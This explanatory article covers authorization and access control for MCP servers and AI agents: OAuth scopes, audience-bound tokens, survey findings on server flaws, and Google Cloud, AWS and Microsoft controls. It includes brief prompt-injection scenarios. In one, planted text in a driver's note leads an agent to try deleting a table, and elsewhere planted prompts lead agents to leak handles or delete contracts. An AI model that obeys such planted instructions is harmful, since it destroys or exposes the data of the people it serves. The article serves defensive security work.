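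Omar's assistant has only read access when he asks it to delete an old draft. The store rejects the call and identifies the missing scope, and the assistant requests a new token with Omar's approval. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that OAuth records consent only when the user grants access. The agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards that the user didn't anticipate.

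Two details can leave the assistant with more access than it needs. First, when it requests the delete scope, it also requests every scope it had before, so that Omar doesn't lose read access. The assistant's permissions can therefore accumulate, and one that deleted a draft in March might still be able to delete contracts in June. Second, if a server names no scope in its first refusal, the assistant requests every scope on the server's published list. The project intends that list to cover only basic use, but if a developer lists every scope, users will be asked to approve all of them the first time they connect.

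### What the checks prevent

Suppose Omar also connects to a free summarising server run by a dishonest operator. The operator receives a token in Omar's name. If the document store accepted any valid token from the same sign-in service, the operator could use this one to read Omar's 500 contracts. Because the token names the summarising server, the store has to refuse it.

Other servers can reject an access token that names its intended server, but this protection depends on the authorization server that issues the token. The assistant must always name the intended server when it requests a token, but some authorization servers don't support this, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. A tool server that accepts tokens with no named recipient loses the protection.

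The rules also forbid the store to pass Omar's token on to the systems behind it. Suppose the store keeps its files in a separate storage service. For forwarding to work, that service would have to accept Omar's token, and anyone who stole the token could then call the service directly, skipping the store's own checks and logs. The store must therefore get a separate token for the storage service.

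In a personal blog post, peteski22 (2025) argues against this ban, saying that company gateways routinely check a token and forward it to the system behind them. An MCP server could do the same after checking who issued the token, which system it is for and when it expires. This would spare companies a second layer of OAuth. The argument is strongest where one company controls every part, as at Pinterest, which already departs from the standard flow by reusing one sign-in across its servers. But the user's application would then hold a token that works directly at the system behind the server, so anyone with that token could bypass the server's limits.

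The ban does little against an attacker who has taken over the server, because the attacker can use whatever separate tokens the server obtains, as with on-behalf-of access at Azure.

The remaining checks protect the sign-in itself.

| Check | What could happen to Omar without it |
|---|---|
| One-time secret (PKCE) | Someone who intercepts the temporary code trades it for a token |
| The code goes only to an address registered in advance | A forged link sends the code to an attacker's website |
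| The client checks which authorization server answered | An attacker who runs one authorization server tricks the assistant into handing over a code from the firm's |
| A server that signs users in to another service asks for consent for each new application | A malicious application benefits from an approval that Omar gave to a different one |

Omar can still defeat all of these checks by approving a malicious application himself.

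### What the rules leave open

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a remote server can accept calls from anyone and still comply with the protocol. The authorization rules also don't cover most local servers, so they don't limit how broad those servers' credentials are or how long the credentials last.

The rules require a remote server to use a separate token for the systems behind it, but they don't require that token to have narrow access. Omar's firm could follow every step above and still run the store with an account that can change all 8,000 contracts. The Azure MCP Server's shared identity is a real example.

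The rules also don't require a server to have an owner. Since July 2026, a server should identify itself with each result, but this identifies only the software, not the team responsible for it. Omar's assistant can find the right sign-in service automatically, but it has no standard way to find out who should repair the store.

### Who does the checking after July 2026

Removing sessions helped companies that run many copies of a server, because any copy can now answer any request. But some tasks need several calls, and a travel server, for example, has to keep track of an unfinished booking between them. The server now gives the model a handle, a short string that identifies the booking, and the model includes it in the next call.

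Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this shifts security work from the protocol to developers and users' machines. A handle is text in the conversation, so planted instructions could lead the agent to reveal it or to use one that an attacker supplied. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, wants servers to check the handle on every request. Kale has similar concerns about two extensions. One lets a server show web pages inside the AI application, where a script that an attacker stored earlier could run. The other handles long jobs, and without sessions the server must record whose job it is.

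The project had given its reasons when it released the revision, several weeks before Kale's article. It said that handles work better than hidden session data because the model can see them and pass them between tools. It also said that each request now carries the operation and the tool's name in its headers, so a gateway can allow or refuse calls without reading their contents. This answers part of the criticism by making it easier to block a tool. But a gateway can't tell from the headers whether a handle belongs to the caller, because the handle is in the body of the request.

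A stolen handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server treats it as proof of identity. The rules still require a token with every request to a protected server. If the travel server checks that the booking belongs to the person named in the token, another user can't use a stolen handle. A misled agent could still cancel the user's own booking, as it could have with sessions.

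Developers have to write the check that links the handle to the user, and Kale is right that many may not. But sessions hadn't solved this problem either. When the protocol still had them, Huang and colleagues found that nearly half of the servers they examined failed to tie permission to the caller. That study advised attaching the caller's identity to the session. The new version has no sessions, so developers who use it need to attach the identity to each request and handle.

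### How public servers check their callers

In 2025 the security company Astrix reviewed about 5,200 servers. It found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Many of these keys are stored in a server's settings and give access to the system behind it. The protocol recommends this for local servers, so the 53% figure is not evidence that developers broke the rules.

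In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured what remote servers require of their callers. They collected 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each an MCP greeting. Valid replies confirmed 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

| What the server asked of callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
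| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 40.55% isn't the share of servers that leak private data. One server, which a company had meant for internal use, belonged to its customer management system and exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

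The sample probably leaves out many well-run servers, because the search engines can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which large services often use. Another scan by the company Censys in late April 2026 found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet, according to Kale. The two counts used different methods, so they don't show growth. The rise from Astrix's 8.5% to 30.45% also doesn't show that OAuth spread quickly, since Astrix didn't limit its review to live remote servers.

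### How well the OAuth servers follow the rules

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers with OAuth handled sign-in. They connected to each one with an ordinary AI coding assistant and their own accounts, recorded the traffic, and looked for missing checks. For some checks, they altered a request to see whether the server would still accept it. They confirmed every reported flaw by hand and stopped before accessing anyone's data.

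All 119 servers in the test had at least one flaw. The table shows six of the nine types that the researchers looked for.

| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could register an application with any return address | 114 | 95.8% |
| The one-time secret was optional or easy to weaken | 81 | 68.1% |
| The consent page didn't show where the code would go | 72 | 60.5% |
| The sign-in accepted a changed return address | 28 | 23.5% |
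| The sign-in accepted an application that had never registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| A used code worked a second time | 6 | 5.0% |

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335, so at least one number must be slightly wrong.

The 119 servers aren't a representative sample of servers with OAuth. The researchers started with the 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers that offered dynamic client registration, because they could test those without arranging access to each one first. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers with strict company access controls. Those 316 may well have been among the best protected.

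The selection of servers matters most for the first row of the table. Dynamic registration is meant to admit unknown applications, so a high failure rate in that row is unsurprising, and servers that use other methods may not have the problem. To exploit it, an attacker also needs a user to open a malicious link and complete the sign-in. The result is still bad without the first row, because 102 of the 119 servers failed on the one-time secret or the consent page, which are separate protections.

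On a server that gave coding assistants access to error reports, such flaws could have let an attacker take over a victim's MCP session after one deceptive sign-in. Another server, which managed databases, sent the user's code to an address that an attacker could change. The researchers reported the flaws, and nine received CVE numbers, seven of them for flaws involving open registration.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers built only what they needed to make the connection work, while the rules changed. Dynamic registration was convenient because ready-made OAuth software already included it. The researchers want the protocol to require restrictions on return addresses and to discourage dynamic registration. The July revision only discouraged dynamic registration, and it doesn't fix servers already in use. Their operators have to limit the return addresses they accept or move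 to metadata documents.

### Approval through an employer's identity provider

In the standard flow, each employee approves each server. A company with 300 employees and eight servers could face up to 2,400 approvals, and its security team may have no single record of them. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) adds that an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Frequent prompts also lead people to approve requests without reading them, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* calls consent fatigue.

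Companies that build agent infrastructure have made the same point. *Solo.io Says MCP Authorization Belongs to Enterprise Identity* (2026) reports that Christian Posta and Louis Ryan of Solo.io consider the authorization rules a "non-starter" for enterprises. They were criticizing the June 2025 version. By the time of the report, in November 2026, the project had released two more versions and an extension that addresses part of the complaint.

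The extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, became stable in June 2026. It moves the decision to the company's identity provider. If Omar's firm used it, an administrator would approve the document store once for the contracts team. When Omar signed in to the assistant, the identity provider would give the assistant a signed statement of who he is. The assistant would exchange this for an access token from the store's authorization server, and Omar would never see a consent screen.

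When Omar leaves the firm, the administrator disables one account. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, companies can use shorter-lived access tokens because renewing them no longer interrupts anyone. If tokens lasted one hour, Omar's last one would stop working within an hour. In the standard flow, a refresh token from the store might have kept working much longer.

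Administrators can also choose which permissions Anthropic's assistant Claude may request for each role, so an employee can't grant "Allow All" through a managed connection. Two settings can weaken this control. If an administrator leaves individual sign-in on as a fallback, Claude offers it whenever the managed route fails. Employees can also add personal connectors alongside the managed ones. A company that wants to prevent grants like the one at Vercel has to restrict both.

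Some companies use the extension. In its June launch announcement, Anthropic named HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the customers introducing it, and quoted an IT engineer whose company had set it up for 2,000 employees. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026) dates its general release for Claude to 24 August. By November, Anthropic's help page listed ten connectors, including Slack, Notion and Supabase, and only one identity provider, Okta. These sources are companies that sell the products involved, and they don't show how many customers have switched the extension on.

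For wider use, the AI application, the identity provider and the server's authorization server must all support the extension. Okta reports that the official MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Java support it, and that Python support is in progress. But Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* explains that the method doesn't work with servers that have no authentication, or with applications that identify themselves through dynamic registration. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 70% of live servers required either no authentication or a static key, so they would have to add OAuth before an employer could manage access to them this way.

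The identity provider controls whether Omar may connect to the store and with which scopes. It doesn't monitor what happens afterwards, according to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026). If Omar's token allows deletion and his assistant follows a planted instruction to delete 30 contracts, the identity provider won't stop it. A company therefore needs a separate check on each tool call.

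## Google Cloud: permissions that apply to tool calls

Google Cloud operates more than 50 remote MCP servers, for services ranging from databases to Gmail, and checks the caller's permissions on each tool call. Google is responsible for the code and the machines, so customers have no server to patch and no server account whose permissions they must limit. Because access depends on the caller, an inventory has to record which identity the agent uses.

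### Two permissions for one call

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* describes two permissions that a caller needs. One is mcp.tools.call on the project, which is the container for a customer's resources. The other is the ordinary permission on the resource itself. For example, an agent can get the description of a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, only if it has permission both to call tools and to view the dataset.

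Administrators usually grant mcp.tools.call through a role called MCP Tool User. The role covers Google Cloud's tools on every MCP server that the project has enabled, but the agent still needs permission on a resource to access its data. An administrator who suspects a prompt injection can revoke the role to stop the agent's calls to these servers without affecting its other access.

The protocol also uses OAuth scopes, alongside these permissions, to limit what a token can be used for. In an example from Google Cloud, a coding assistant requests only a read-only scope. The developer sets that scope in the assistant's settings and can change it later, but can't change the permissions if somebody else administers the project.

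### Rules that look at the tool

Google Cloud has allow policies, which grant permissions, and deny policies, which block permissions even if an allow policy grants them. Both can test details of a tool call, but not the same details.

| Detail of the call | Allow policy | Deny policy |
|---|---|---|
| Service, such as BigQuery | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the tool | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the tool only reads | No | Yes |
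| OAuth client ID of the application | No | Yes |

An administrator can use an allow policy to let one employee call only the tool that lists virtual machines. Allow policies can't check the client ID, so approving a single AI application requires a deny policy. Google's example denies every tool call that comes from any other application. According to Google Cloud, its servers don't accept dynamic client registration or client ID metadata documents, so somebody has to create a client ID in advance for any application that signs users in with one. This is less convenient than the protocol intends, but it leaves the administrator's company with a list of those applications.

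The read-only test relies on each tool's label. A dishonest author could mislabel a tool on an unknown server, but Google both runs these servers and writes their labels. Google's sample policy treats an unlabelled tool as one that can make changes, so it blocks the tool. A tool that can both read and write would presumably have no read-only label, and the policy would then block it even when the agent only needed to read.

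### One policy, worked through

In an invented example, a delivery company keeps its records in one project with 40 BigQuery datasets and 20 storage buckets. Ines, a data engineer, is responsible for an agent that explains late deliveries. The agent has its own identity, which has the MCP Tool User role and can read everything in the project. An administrator adds a deny policy that blocks this identity from calling any tool not labeled read-only.

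1. The agent calls a tool that reads drivers' notes. The tool is labelled read-only, so the deny policy doesn't apply. The agent has both permissions and gets the notes.
2. One note contains planted text telling the agent to delete the complaints table, and the model obeys. The deny policy covers the deletion tool, so Google returns an error and the table stays.
3. Ines removes an old test table through Google Cloud's website. The policy names only the agent and concerns only tool calls, so it doesn't affect her.

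The deletion in the second step would have failed even without the deny policy, because the agent could only read the data. The policy matters if somebody later widens the agent's role to fix an unrelated problem, though even then it leaves the gap shown in the last column.

| Who acts, and how | Agent's role can only read | Agent's role can also write |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, through Google's MCP tools | Reads | Reads |
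| Agent, through a command line | Reads | Changes anything in the project |
| Thief with the agent's working credential | Reads | Changes anything in the project |
| Ines, through the website | Makes changes | Makes changes |

The deny policy applies only to requests made through MCP. BigQuery also accepts other requests, and for those it checks only the permission on the data. A company should therefore set the narrow role first and treat the deny policy as a second safeguard. As with Supabase's read-only mode, neither measure keeps the data secret from an attacker who can mislead the agent.

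If Ines connects a coding assistant with her own login, the policy doesn't cover it, and the assistant can delete tables through Google's tools. Google's sample policy avoids this by applying to all users instead of one agent. Ines's assistant could then only read data through the tools, but Ines could still make changes on the website. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, an administrator can attach such a policy to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation.

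### Documented limits

Google Cloud's *Access control with Identity and Access Management* says that servers from outside Google don't require the MCP Tool User role and that these policies can't restrict access to them. A company that uses GitHub's server, or a local server somebody downloaded, needs a gateway or another control to restrict those calls. If such a server reads a BigQuery dataset, the ordinary permission on the dataset still applies.

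The tool conditions also can't control Google's own MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises projects and folders. Google checks mcp.tools.call on a project, but Resource Manager handles requests that don't belong to one. An administrator could easily miss that a read-only policy attached to the whole organisation doesn't cover this server. The agent's ordinary roles have to limit its access there.

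The tool conditions apply only to mcp.tools.call, and a deny policy can't combine them with other permissions. Administrators also can't combine them with tags, the labels that companies attach to resources, so a single condition can't block write tools on everything tagged "production". The Google Cloud console, the website where most administrators manage access, lacks the settings for service and tool name, so administrators have to use the command-line program instead. A reviewer who works only in the console may overlook these policies, so it makes sense to keep a copy of each one with the agent's inventory entry.

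### A separate identity for each agent

Ines's agent is easy to restrict because it has its own identity. Google Cloud warns that an agent using a person's login has the same permissions as that person, and that its actions appear in the logs as theirs. A narrow policy would then restrict the person as well. For production work, Google recommends a separate identity, so that a company can limit what the agent may do and recognise its calls in the logs. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* adds that each agent should have a dedicated service account and shouldn't reuse an existing one. An existing account may have permissions from an unrelated job.

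Google also has a newer kind of account called Agent Identity. Several programs can share a service account, other identities can be allowed to impersonate it, and developers can create keys for it that last for years. Programs don't share an Agent Identity by default, and nobody can impersonate it or create long-lived keys for it. Google ties its access tokens to the agent's certificate, so a copied token should be useless without that certificate. An attacker who controls the machine where the agent runs may be able to use both the token and the certificate.

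The service behind Agent Identity can also store API keys and users' OAuth tokens for other systems. An inventory entry that lists only the agent's Google permissions would omit these credentials and so understate the damage the agent could do.

A separate identity suits an agent that does one job for one team. If 30 employees with different rights share the agent, its single identity creates the same problem as the shared account on the Azure MCP Server, so on-behalf-of access is better. With Agent Identity, an agent can act either for itself or for a user.

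Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends that each identity also have a named owner and a written purpose. To keep permissions from building up, as they do on a shared account, Microsoft suggests a small permanent role, with extra rights that expire when a particular task is done.

### Measuring reach before an incident

Google's Policy Analyzer works out who has access to which resources, so a company can see what an agent's identity could access before anybody misuses it. Policy Analyzer also has its own MCP server, which lets an agent run these queries. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, the server can list the resources that a given identity can access, or the identities that can access a given resource.

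The administrator looks up which resources in the project the identity of Ines's agent can read, and gets a list of 40 datasets and 20 buckets. The administrator then checks Google Cloud's audit logs, which record calls to its MCP servers, and finds that the agent has read three datasets and no buckets in the past 90 days. Access to the other 57 resources adds to the damage from a theft without helping anyone. After checking with Ines that no yearly report needs them, the administrator limits the role to the three datasets.

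If a log has no entries for a resource, the administrator can conclude that the resource went unused only if the log records reads. The agent may also have accessed data without using MCP, so the administrator should check the data services' logs as well.

The analysis can be wrong in both directions. It looks only at allow policies, so it may list a resource that a deny policy protects. That makes the reach look too large, which is the safer mistake. Three other gaps can make it look too small:

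- The MCP version analyses one project at a time. It can miss access to other projects, and possibly roles that somebody granted on the folder above.
- It doesn't check by default whether the identity can act as a service account. An agent with few rights of its own might be able to borrow an account with many, so the administrator should switch this check on.
- It covers Google's permissions and not the agent's other tools, such as an email server or a stored key for a help desk.

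Companies have to work out the last of these themselves because, as Microsoft points out, connections that look harmless individually can together give much broader access.

### The analysis is sensitive too

Google Cloud's *Use the Policy Analyzer remote MCP server* includes a sample question about which identities can delete BigQuery datasets in a project. Auditors need that list, but it would also help an attacker who has just broken in, who usually doesn't know which accounts are worth stealing. An agent with this tool can reveal who has which permissions in a company, even if it can't open any customer records.

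The server also has a tool that exports the results to a table or a storage bucket, and anyone who can read that table or bucket can then read them. A second copy may end up in the logs, because Google's Model Armor filter, which screens tool calls for harmful content, records the full text of what it screens when its logging is switched on.

The server's OAuth scope is broader than the task requires, because it lets the holder "see, edit, configure, and delete" the inventory data behind the analysis. The caller's IAM permissions limit access more tightly. Google turns the server on whenever a customer enables the Policy Analyzer API, so a company may have it without choosing to offer it to agents.

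A company could give the necessary roles to one audit identity and use a deny policy to block everyone else's tool calls to this service. The agent that uses the identity shouldn't read text from outsiders or have a tool that sends messages out. The inventory should list an owner for the server in the security team and treat the server as sensitive, even though it mostly reads settings.

### AWS: conditions that recognise MCP calls

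AWS no longer requires separate permissions for its managed MCP servers. When an agent calls one of these servers, the server passes the request on with the caller's own permissions and marks it as an MCP call. AWS policies can then test whether a request came through any managed server, and which one. An administrator can let a developer delete stored files by hand but refuse the same deletion through an agent, or block all calls through these servers across an organisation.

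AWS's rules can be more exact than Google's because they can name an action and a resource, such as deleting files from one bucket. AWS needs this precision because a single tool on its main server can run any of more than 15,000 operations, according to the company. A rule based on the tool's name would either allow or block nearly all of them.

The conditions don't detect an agent that reaches AWS by another route. Many coding assistants can run commands on the developer's machine, and a command that deletes a file, for example, goes to AWS directly, without the mark. AWS acknowledges this and recommends narrow permissions on the role itself, since those apply to every route. It also advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has. Servers that a company runs itself, including AWS's open-source ones, don't add the mark either. Their developers can attach a similar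 tag, but the company then has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

Some early customers wrote deny rules with the old MCP permissions, and AWS warns that these rules no longer have any effect. An administrator who reads one may believe that agents are blocked when they aren't. Anyone with such a rule should rewrite it with the new conditions and test it with a real call.

Two more settings affect how well a company can respond to an incident. AWS classes calls from its MCP servers to other services as data events, and customers have to turn on logging for those events. Cancelling an agent's OAuth refresh token leaves its current access token working for up to an hour. AWS describes a policy that blocks the affected sign-in session immediately, and incident teams would benefit from preparing it in advance.

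### Microsoft: identities for agents in Entra

Microsoft's equivalent limits what the agent's account can access and has no condition for individual tool calls. Its Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity, created from a template called a blueprint. An administrator can assign that identity a role on a single Azure resource, such as permission to read one vault of secrets. An agent acting for a user can't exceed the user's access. Microsoft also blocks agents from receiving certain powerful permissions, such as the Global Administrator role or full control of all user accounts.

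Microsoft says that agents can receive only lower-privileged directory roles, yet its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, which manages a company's email system. For *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the security firm Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 API permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and accepted 944, including six that the firm considers dangerous. The firm found no restrictions on Azure roles, so an administrator could make an agent the owner of the resources it works with. The tests don't show whether any company has granted these permissions, but customers can't rely on Microsoft to refuse every excessive one.

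Agents hold the permissions, but the blueprint they were made from holds the credentials. Microsoft lets an administrator stop every agent made from a blueprint by disabling the blueprint. However, anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can act as any of those agents. Microsoft limits some outside platforms to 250 agents per blueprint but sets no such limit for its own platforms. A company can reduce the damage from a stolen credential by using separate blueprints for agents that handle sensitive data.

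Compass Security found that permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint don't appear on the agent's own record, so a reviewer who wants to know what the agent can access also has to check the blueprint and the permissions that the company approved for it. By default, Microsoft's audit logs list an agent's actions in the same way as any other program's, so an investigator has to look up each account to find out whether it belongs to an agent.

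Entra separates owners from sponsors, though an inventory might record both under one name. A blueprint's owner can add credentials to it, so an attacker who takes over the owner's account may gain access to all the blueprint's agents. A sponsor is also responsible for an agent, but Compass Security found that sponsors could change only the list of sponsors. The manager who answers for an agent's purpose can therefore be its sponsor, and only the few people who maintain it need to be owners.

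The accounts that manage agents also need limits. Entra has an administrator role for managing agents, and *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, from the security company Silverfort, reports that holders of this role could also take ownership of the accounts of ordinary applications. If one of those applications had high privileges, the administrator could gain them too. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) dates the repair to 9 April.
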